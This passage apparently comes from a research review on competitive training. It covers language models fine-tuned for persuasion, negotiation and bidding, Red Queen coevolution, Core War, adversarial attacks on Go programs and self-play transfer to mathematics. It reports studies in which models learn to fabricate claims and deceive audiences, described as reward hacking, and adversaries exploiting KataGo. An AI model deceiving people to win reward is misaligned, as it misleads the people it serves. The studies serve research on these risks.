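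This is weaker evidence than it looks. If two messages are equally persuasive, a forced choice between them will split close to 50–50, whether both are honest or both are false. The small differences show that the two methods work about equally well, which was already clear from their results against the untrained model. In elections, for example, those results averaged 3.3 and 4.0 points, so a difference of about 0.7 points was expected.

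The two versions are also unusually similar rivals. They started from the same network and learned from the same simulated audience, and text feedback includes everything in rejection fine-tuning. Competing companies might use different models and discover different ways to persuade people, so one could keep an advantage. El and Zou report no matches between Qwen and Llama. Even between versions of the same model, one sometimes kept an advantage. Qwen's social media posts with text feedback beat those with rejection fine-tuning by 3.6 points, almost half of the 7.5 points by which they beat the untrained model's posts.

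A better test would let the audience reject both messages and would tell them the truth afterwards. Researchers could then compare how satisfied people were when neither seller, one seller or both sellers had trained.

#### A bargaining experiment in which both sides can lose

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies negotiations in which both sides can lose out. A buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers. The buyer's maximum price is always above the seller's minimum, so both can gain from a deal, and the gap between the two prices is the total gain available. If they don't agree within a few rounds, both get nothing.

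Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own share of the gap. Training only the buyer lowered the price by 45% of the gap when the buyer knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know the buyer's. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% in the reverse situation, depending on the algorithm. GPT-5.2's ratings of the agents' honesty, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

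The researchers also trained one network to play both roles against itself. It reached fewer deals than the untrained model, and where only one side knew the other's limit, the buyer and seller together lost up to 14% of the available gain. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that training both sides can destroy value. The result doesn't fully meet the shared-loss test, because the seller sometimes came out ahead. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the gap compared with the untrained model, while the buyer lost 22%.

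The lost deals probably resulted more from tough bargaining than from lying. In an example from the self-play training, the messages were about as bland as before, but the offers went beyond what the other side could accept. A buyer and a seller also don't compete for the same audience, so the result may not apply to two sellers who want the same customer.

### Deception without a rival

Language models can learn to deceive an audience even when they have no competitor. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small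 bonus for correct formatting.

When a juror started at a probability of 10%, Qwen3-8B raised it by 37 points before training and 86 points afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, since the models also became worse at recognising it.

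Rivalry therefore isn't necessary for this kind of deception, which fits the definition of reward hacking. Competition may still give companies a reason to train models this way. El and Zou always had the audience choose between two messages, so their results don't show whether the models would have become less misleading if the audience had rated each message separately.

Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that honesty can be a disadvantage, at least with an AI juror. When they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic in a conversation, Qwen3-8B used 55% fewer of these tactics. But the model's effect on the juror grew by only 26% during training, whereas it more than doubled without the penalty. If customers respond as the juror did, a company that penalised deception would lose sales to one that didn't, though Hackenburg and colleagues' results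 with people give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Larger models and repeated adaptation

El and Zou trained small models for only one round. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, the model they used to simulate the audience. It gained 8.1 points in sales with rejection fine-tuning and 6.4 with text feedback, but on social media it gained 1.7 points with one method and lost 1.0 with the other. They didn't report how often the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini misled the audience. OpenAI's safety system blocked the election training but allowed training on the other two tasks.

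*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used six much larger models that were among the leaders in late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two agents bid for a client's contract, and each had a private profile of what it could really deliver. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who could see the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, but its network didn't change.

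When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% afterwards. The share of their turns with deception rose for all six, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. But from the start, the models had made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. They had also seen their opponent's bids by the time they revised their own, so they may have won more often for reasons other than deception. When Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed deception before any revision, the models deceived more but generally didn't win more.

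Agents told to look for honest strategies also did well, and Gemini won every contract. But under those instructions, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five separate deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance, so the experiment doesn't show how well an honest bidder would do.

A single revision also can't show whether deception keeps growing as rivals respond to one another. *CHASE* (2026) followed a simulated population of content creators for 20 rounds as they rewrote their documents so that a language model would rank them higher. Across the six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became less closely related to separately judged document quality. The ranking model stayed the same, so creators could keep exploiting the same preferences.

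## Adapting to opponents that keep changing

Content creators who write for an unchanging ranking model have a fixed target, but animals rarely do, because their predators, prey and parasites evolve too. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that this continual adaptation between species matters more to evolution than changes in the physical environment. He called the idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she has to run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

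Van Valen used fossil evidence on the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Older groups seemed just as likely to die out as new ones, which was surprising because they had had longer to adapt and should have been safer. Van Valen's explanation was that a group's rivals and enemies adapt as fast as it does, so adapting helps the group keep up but never makes it safer. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) traces this explanation to interactions between connected species.

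According to *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014), the explanation has been very influential, although researchers have since questioned the fossil evidence. The paper adds that theory supports it better for some kinds of conflict than for others. Parasites and hosts can keep adapting to each other indefinitely, but species that compete for the same food tend to evolve to use different food, which weakens the competition. Agents that train in a fixed game can't weaken their competition this way, because the game has only one prize.

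### Escalation and cycling

In escalation, a trait keeps growing. Camellia fruits have thick walls that protect their seeds from weevils, and the weevils have long snouts for boring through the walls. Thicker walls favour weevils with longer snouts, which in turn favour even thicker walls.

In cycling, strategies replace one another in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, parasites that can infect the most common type of host do well, which makes that type rarer. Another type then becomes the most common, and parasites that can infect it do well instead.

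Escalation is more likely than cycling to produce a wasteful positional trait. A strategy in a cycle fails the private-gain test because it helps against some rivals and hurts against others. For example, switching from rock to scissors helps against paper but hurts against scissors. Cycling therefore doesn't leave every agent with the same wasteful trait, but it does waste training, because agents keep relearning strategies that earlier versions had already learned.

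Escalation can turn into cycling as a trait's drawbacks grow. In one experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, a bacterium became more and more resistant to a virus, and the virus became better at infecting it. Later the escalation stopped, and different types of bacterium and virus replaced one another instead, apparently because resistance had come to reduce the bacterium's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarcer and resistance reduces fitness more, the two species cycled from the start. An agent whose reward leaves out a trait's drawbacks has no such reason to stop escalating.

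Rivals can also improve without doing either. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) evolved simple digital organisms, some of which became predators. The prey got better at avoiding attacks, and the attack rate fell by about a third. They did so partly by trying different ways of moving and turning that were no more complex than the old ones, rather than simply moving more and more. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase.

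### Why win rates cannot show progress

As Dawkins and Krebs warned, rivals that improve together can keep the same win rate. The rate can also stay the same when both get worse. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed this problem in 1995 for simulations in which two populations evolve against each other.

An unbroken run of victories over predecessors doesn't show that agents are improving. If each new agent learns only to beat the one before it at rock-paper-scissors, the first might play rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every new agent beats its predecessor every time, but the fourth is no better than the first.

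Cliff and Miller solved this by saving the best agent of each generation and, after training, making the latest agent play opponents from every earlier generation. If it has really progressed, it should tend to do better against older opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the sixth agent plays scissors, so it would beat the fifth, lose to the fourth, draw with the third, beat the second and lose to the first.

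An agent can beat the opponents it trained against and still lose to an unfamiliar one. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), past opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). Nobody can test an agent against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress with opponents from separate training runs. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and agents most often cycled through similar strategies, abandoning and then rediscovering them.

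Training methods are also hard to compare, because an agent can score highly either by being strong or by facing weak opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by entering the agents from every method into one tournament.

### Evolving programs in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that fight each other in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory, a loop of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its rivals' code, and tries to crash its rivals by placing invalid instructions where they will run next. Some warriors scatter these instructions through the memory,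 some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before attacking.

At each moment of a battle, the warriors still running split that moment's points equally. If two warriors fight for 2 points and one destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. As long as one warrior survives, the total is the same however they fight, so these scores can't show a shared loss.

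The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with one warrior as the opponent.
2. Take a warrior from the current collection and ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to change its code in ways that might improve it.
3. Run the changed warrior in 20 battles against the opponents, with random starting positions.
4. Sort it by how many threads (parallel processes) it starts and how much memory it covers, and keep it if it is the best so far of its type.
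5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, add the best warrior to the opponents, and begin a new round.

Sorting the warriors by type protects unusual ones that are weak now but might become strong after a later change. When Kumar and colleagues removed this protection, the search found worse warriors. The old champions never change, so each new warrior has to beat programs that can't respond to it. The history length, K, is the maximum number of old champions it faces. With K = 1, it faces only the previous champion.

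#### One opponent at a time

In the first experiment, which stopped after one round, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, and 89.1% lost to at least one. Without evolution, a single warrior from the language model beat only 1.7% on average, and a set of eight together beat 22.1%.

But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 opponents on average. The 96.3% is the score of a large team in which a different specialist can handle each opponent. Most of what helped a warrior against one opponent was of little use against the rest.

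#### Many rounds

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full procedure from 96 different starting warriors. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the best warriors, which they highlighted, beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%.

They also counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. A longer history helps because it gives an agent less reason to abandon a strategy that still works against older opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an agent plays paper and its past opponents are rock and then paper, it should switch to scissors when it considers only the latest opponent. When it considers both, it should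 stay with paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, whereas scissors beats paper but loses to rock.

The results suggest that training against one fixed opponent tends to produce traits that work only on that opponent, while training against many different ones favours traits that work more widely. However, generality also rose at K = 1, when each warrior faced a single opponent that changed from round to round. Even then, each search started from all the earlier champions, so new warriors could inherit code that had worked against older opponents.

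Generality here means success only within Core War. Crashing rival programs in a simulated memory has no obvious value elsewhere, and beating 317 of them instead of one doesn't show that the skill transfers to any other task.

The evolved warriors also converged on similar behaviour, though not on similar code. The best ones tended to run many threads, since an enemy has to stop every thread to win. Extra threads don't give a warrior more computing time, because the simulator executes only one instruction per warrior in each step. This is a reason to doubt that the trait would escalate wastefully, with every warrior running more threads just to keep up. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether warriors would be better off if all of them ran fewer threads.

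### Choosing which opponents to keep

Keeping every past opponent is the simplest way to build a broad pool, but it may not be the best. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared four methods on simulated robots. Predators tried to touch slightly faster prey, which tried to escape. The Archive method saved the best robot of each generation and drew ten opponents at random from the whole collection. Maxsolve* removed weak robots from the collection once it was full. Archive* evolved ten populations at once and combined their best robots.

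The Generalist method kept 80 robots on each side and no collection of past champions. It trained copies of ten of the robots against ten strong opponents, then tested the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaced one of the worst robots only if it did better in this wider test. The method therefore discarded changes that helped against the ten training opponents but not against opponents in general.

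Each method had the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps, including the steps for the wider tests, and ran ten times. The best robots then played the best opponents from all four methods. Scores range from 0 to 1, and predators score more for faster captures and prey for longer escapes:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
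| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist robots improved in every phase of training. The others sometimes got worse, even though they faced opponents from their whole history. Testing on opponents outside the training set seems to have mattered more than keeping old ones, at least in this game.

Anne and colleagues also found that choosing opponents by their results helps. In Pong and two chasing games, their older method chose opponents that behaved differently from one another. Such opponents can still share a weakness, so the researchers tried choosing opponents whose results ranked the other side's agents in different orders. This method and another based on tournament results produced stronger and more varied agents.

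#### Wind turbines with falsified sensors

Training against a narrow pool of opponents can sometimes give better results than training against a broad one. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller for two simulated turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind reaching the rear one, so turning the front turbine slightly to the side can raise their combined output. An adversary falsified the sensor readings, within limits such as 10 degrees for wind direction, and its reward was the negative of the controller's.

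Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training:

| Method | Adversaries that a controller trained against |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Only the latest one |
| Pooled | All earlier ones, plus random sensor errors |
| Simultaneous | One that was learning at the same time |

They then tested the best controller from each method, along with one trained only on random errors, against the strongest adversaries. In its worst case, the sequentially trained controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that didn't steer. The controller trained on random errors lost 39% in its worst case, and another lost 32%.

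This is weak evidence for training against only the latest opponent. Some of the sequentially trained controllers lost the ability to work in ordinary conditions, and later ones had to relearn it. With accurate sensors or random errors, the pooled controllers did best in almost every round. Quick and colleagues chose the best controller from any round of each method, which favours a method whose results vary widely. They warn that repeating the training with different random numbers would almost certainly change the results.

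Even so, an engineer can reasonably choose the best controller, and a sequence that cycles may pass through a very good one. But the engineer needs a broad set of test opponents to recognise it, even if training used only one at a time.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo became far better than any person by playing against copies of itself, but this training left a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo often fails to detect that a group is in danger when it forms a closed loop.

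*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed this weakness by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. It beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search (visits) per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play. The same adversary loses to amateur players, whom KataGo would easily beat, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

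The weakness is a missing skill, not a costly trait, so it isn't a wasteful positional trait. It does show that a program can have a major weakness that games against its own copies don't reveal. KataGo's developer, posting on a Go forum as hexahedron, suggests that networks trained this way learn the wrong way to judge whether a group is safe. Other Go programs, including Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt, have the same weakness, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack's website.

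All of those programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches. To test whether that design caused the weakness, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a strong program with a vision transformer instead. The attack beat that program too. They think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration. Copies that never try to capture a loop don't learn that loops can be dangerous.

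Self-play can leave other gaps. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the actions available to agents that had learned poker and other games by self-play. Removing well-chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a small version of poker and 4.8 times as much in a larger one, and more training didn't repair the damage.

#### How well the defences work

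From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to defend it by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with dangerous loops. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues could still train new adversaries that beat them.

They also tried a longer arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The table shows how new attacks performed against both defences:

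| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by KataGo | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | New version of the loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | New adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
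| Nine-round arms race | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The last figure, from *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the attack's website, shows that the arms race provided some protection. The new adversary rarely won once KataGo searched more deeply. But training the adversary took less than 5% as much computing power as training the defended program, and 512 visits is already well above what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

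With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries could generally beat earlier versions of KataGo, so the arms race didn't go in circles. But KataGo's defences didn't extend to adversaries it hadn't met. Every adversary in the series attacked a loop of stones, and the differences between their attacks would hardly matter to a human player. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular loops without learning the general rule that a loop can be captured.

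These tests stop at the version from May 2024, so they can't show how vulnerable today's KataGo is. In an August 2026 livestream, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people could beat the best programs by playing chaotic moves that look stupid, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark but includes no games that would confirm it. A proper test would train a new adversary against the current version and measure how much computing power the adversary needs to win.

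## Whether skills learned in competition are useful elsewhere

Researchers tested KataGo only at Go and the evolved warriors only at Core War, so neither result shows whether skills learned in competition are useful elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to give an agent trained in competition a different task and compare it with an agent that never competed.

### Wrestlers in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to wrestle. A wrestler earned 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw. Early in training it also earned points for staying upright near the centre, because an agent that can't stand almost never wins by chance.

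The researchers then removed the opponent and hit the wrestler with gusts of wind, which it had never experienced. With the weakest gusts, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a humanoid trained alone to walk averaged 179. With gusts three times as strong, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

Staying upright while being pushed is a large part of wrestling, so the new task was close to the old one. The walker was also a weak comparison, because it had learned to move forward rather than stay in place and had never been pushed. A humanoid trained alone to stand while being shoved at random might have done as well as the wrestler. The experiment therefore shows that competition taught a useful skill, but not that competition was necessary to learn it.

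### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI ran a wider range of tests on its hide-and-seek agents. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. Seekers received the opposite score.

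After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. The seekers then used those ramps to climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter.

Some of these tricks have little use elsewhere. Locking ramps away helps only against a seeker that would use one, and riding on boxes depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets agents move themselves without touching the ground. Moving and arranging boxes looks more widely useful. Baker and colleagues tested this by retraining the agents on five new tasks with the same objects and controls. They compared the retrained agents with agents that had no earlier training and with agents that had first explored the space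 for a "curiosity" reward, given for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and count how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
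| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as no earlier training, but learned slightly more slowly |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too specific to the game to be reused in retraining. On this view, the gains on the first three tasks came from better ways of representing objects and rooms, not from the skills.

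In tests of agents from different stages of the arms race, those from later stages remembered more when finding their way around, but were not consistently better at moving objects and building. The later rounds of strategy and counter-strategy therefore seem to have added little to the skill that looked most useful.

### From small games to mathematics

Language models make it possible to test transfer between much less similar tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three text games and then tested them mainly on mathematics and science questions. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a negotiation in which two players trade wood and gold. One network played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. Its only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

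One difficulty is that the two sides often have unequal chances. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side shows less skill. Liu and colleagues correct for this with role-conditioned advantage estimation, which compares each result with the usual result for that game and side:

A = R − b

R is the reward and b is a running average of past rewards for the same game and role. After each game, the new b is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the latest reward. Training makes the model's responses more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that depends on A's size.

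If the first player has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a loss counts as −1.4 for the first and −0.6 for the second. A single average for both players would correct nothing, because in a zero-sum game it would always be zero.

Without the correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only their moves after about 200 training steps, although other parts of the paper put the collapse nearer 100 or 150. Their average score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to large random swings in the training signal.

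With the correction, self-play did not lead to longer and longer reasoning. Responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, which is only a few hundred tokens and well below the limit of 8,192. The models were not penalized for using more tokens, but they may have kept responses short because more thought hardly helps in such simple games.

#### Scores before and after

The table shows average percentage scores on eight reasoning tests. For the middle column, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

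| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points from self-play, while the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average to 43.4%, which was most of the improvement it got from training on three games.

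Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning in the games that also work in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it. The same habits appear in both places, but these figures don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

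### Rewarding general reasoning

A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. SPIRAL rewards both equally. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that rewarding only wins therefore reinforces tricks specific to the game along with reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. Their method changes SPIRAL's training signal A to

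A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 assigns both scores based on the model's reasoning. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, combining marks for abstract concepts, clear structure and appeal to principles. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent from turn to turn.

A win that SPIRAL would count as 0.6 counts as 0.8 if the reasoning gets the top mark on both scores, and as 0 if φ and ψ are both 0. But a low φ also shrinks the penalty for losing. A loss that SPIRAL would count as −1.4 keeps its full weight if the reasoning was general, and has no effect if φ and ψ are 0. The first term therefore makes the model learn mainly from games in which it reasoned in general terms, whether it won or lost. It favours general reasoning only if such reasoning wins more often.

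The average φ rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 during training, and human raters found the model's reasoning more abstract than SPIRAL's. However, a model can mention expected values without calculating them correctly. Feng and colleagues present the remark that folding early can be "a strategic move to bluff later" as abstract thinking, but it is still advice about poker. The test scores are needed to judge whether the reasoning is useful elsewhere.

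### Why the two papers disagree

Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL themselves, using its published code and Qwen3-4B-Base. Their results differ sharply from the original ones on AMC-23, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. Liu and colleagues report a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. In the rerun, the untrained model scored 50% and the SPIRAL model 45%. The table compares the two papers' results on several tests:

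| Test | Original: untrained | Original: SPIRAL | Rerun: untrained | Rerun: SPIRAL | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC-23 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 9.6 | 19.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 73.4 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average of the eight tests in the original | 34.0 | 44.5 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

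The averages for STRATAGEM and the SPIRAL rerun leave out a coding test that Feng and colleagues added. STRATAGEM clearly beats their rerun, but its average is slightly below the one Liu and colleagues originally reported for SPIRAL. How much the new weighting helps therefore depends on which SPIRAL result is more typical.

#### Small tests

All the AMC-23 scores that Feng and colleagues report are multiples of 2.5, which fits a test of 40 questions answered once each. If so, the fall from 50% to 45% means 18 correct answers instead of 20, which could easily be due to chance. Similarly, STRATAGEM's doubled score on AIME 2024 would be a rise from three correct answers out of 30 to six.

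Liu and colleagues reduced this kind of luck by having the model answer each AMC-23 question 32 times and averaging the results. Their untrained model averaged 42.4%, or about 17 correct answers out of 40, so it could well get 20 in a single attempt. The trained model's result is harder to explain, because a model that is right 61.6% of the time should get about 25 answers right and would get 18 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The rerun probably produced a weaker model than the original, which can happen by chance when the same training method is run twice. Its lower score on the much larger MMLU-Pro test also suggests this.

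#### Evaluation settings

The same untrained model also scores differently in the two papers, with 73.4% on MATH500 in one and 65.8% in the other, a gap of 38 questions. Since no game training was involved, the gap must come mostly from how each team prompted the model and marked its answers. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The gains reported in the two papers agree better on the larger tests. SPIRAL raised the MATH500 score by 4.8 points in the original and 5.2 in the rerun, and the MMLU-Pro score by 11.3 and 6.7 points. The rerun also found a 9.5-point gain in writing code, which the original didn't test. Some of the MMLU-Pro gain is uncertain in both papers, because Liu and colleagues gave worked examples in the prompt to the untrained model but not to the trained one. Feng and colleagues list the same score for the untrained model, so they probably reused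 it.

Overall, the rerun supports SPIRAL's claim that scores rise after self-play, but with an average gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5.

#### Models that improve with meaningless rewards

A model whose scores rise after training on games may not have learned to reason from them. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Training may simply bring out abilities those models already had.

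This can't explain all of SPIRAL's results, because Octothinker-8B-Base, which isn't a Qwen model, gained 8 points. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, and its performance collapsed. They take this as evidence that arbitrary rewards aren't enough, but a win against a random opponent still carries some information about which moves are good. A stricter check would be to train on the same games but choose the winner by coin toss.

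Learning to answer in the right format may explain more. In Feng and colleagues' version of the training, the prompts for both the games and the maths problems include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A base model that often fails to do this could gain many points on the maths problems just by learning the format.

SPIRAL's results on other games suggest that format mattered. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. The untrained model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling a die. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games, the same as the standard instruction-following version. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the improvement probably came from learning to make valid moves.

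The imitation runs help separate gains in skill from gains in formatting, since copying 25,000 games should also teach a model how to present its answers. Self-play still beat imitation by 4.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 6.8 for Octothinker. These differences are better estimates of what playing the games added than the full gains of 10.5 and 8.0.

#### Whether the opponent has to improve

Training against a fixed opponent, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also raised the models' reasoning test scores, but by less than self-play did. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. The self-play model kept winning about half its games, but it was playing a slightly earlier version of itself, so its win rate does not measure its progress.

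*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) found a similar pattern in an older mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. Faced with an attacking strategy that neither had seen, a defender trained against a learning attacker did better than one trained only against the best possible attacker. The task was the same, so this shows transfer only to a new opponent.

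### Training in company and testing alone

Researchers can also find out what rivals contribute by training agents in a group and then testing each one alone at the same task. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) did this in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* with a game about young clams.

Each clam starts near the centre of a map and can settle at any time. Once it settles, it can't move, but it grows a shell and earns reward for the rest of the game's 250 steps. Patches of extra food lie more than ten steps away, out of sight. A clam that trains alone soon learns to settle at once because swimming earns no reward, so it never finds the food.

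In a group, agents playing clams earn no reward if they settle so close together that their shells touch. They learn to spread out, and some reach the food. Leibo and colleagues let each group grow when its members did well, which increased the crowding. When they then tested the agents alone, the agents still swam to the food, although they no longer had anyone to avoid. Agents trained only alone never learned to do this, and agents with an added curiosity reward found the food only occasionally. Groups fixed at 32 agents also found it, but less reliably, and eventually went back to settling immediately.

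This comparison is fairer than the one between the wrestler and the walker because all the agents were learning the same task. Of these experiments, it also comes closest to directly testing whether skills are useful outside competition, since an agent that had learned only how to beat rivals would do no better alone. But the result depends on where the designers put the food. On a map without food, a clam that had learned to swim 12 steps before settling would lose about 5% of its reward when alone.

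The clams also weren't in a two-player, zero-sum game. Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, point out that self-play in such games can settle on a strategy that takes little intelligence. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which can't lose on average but also doesn't exploit an opponent that always plays rock.

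### A pointless rule that helps agents learn

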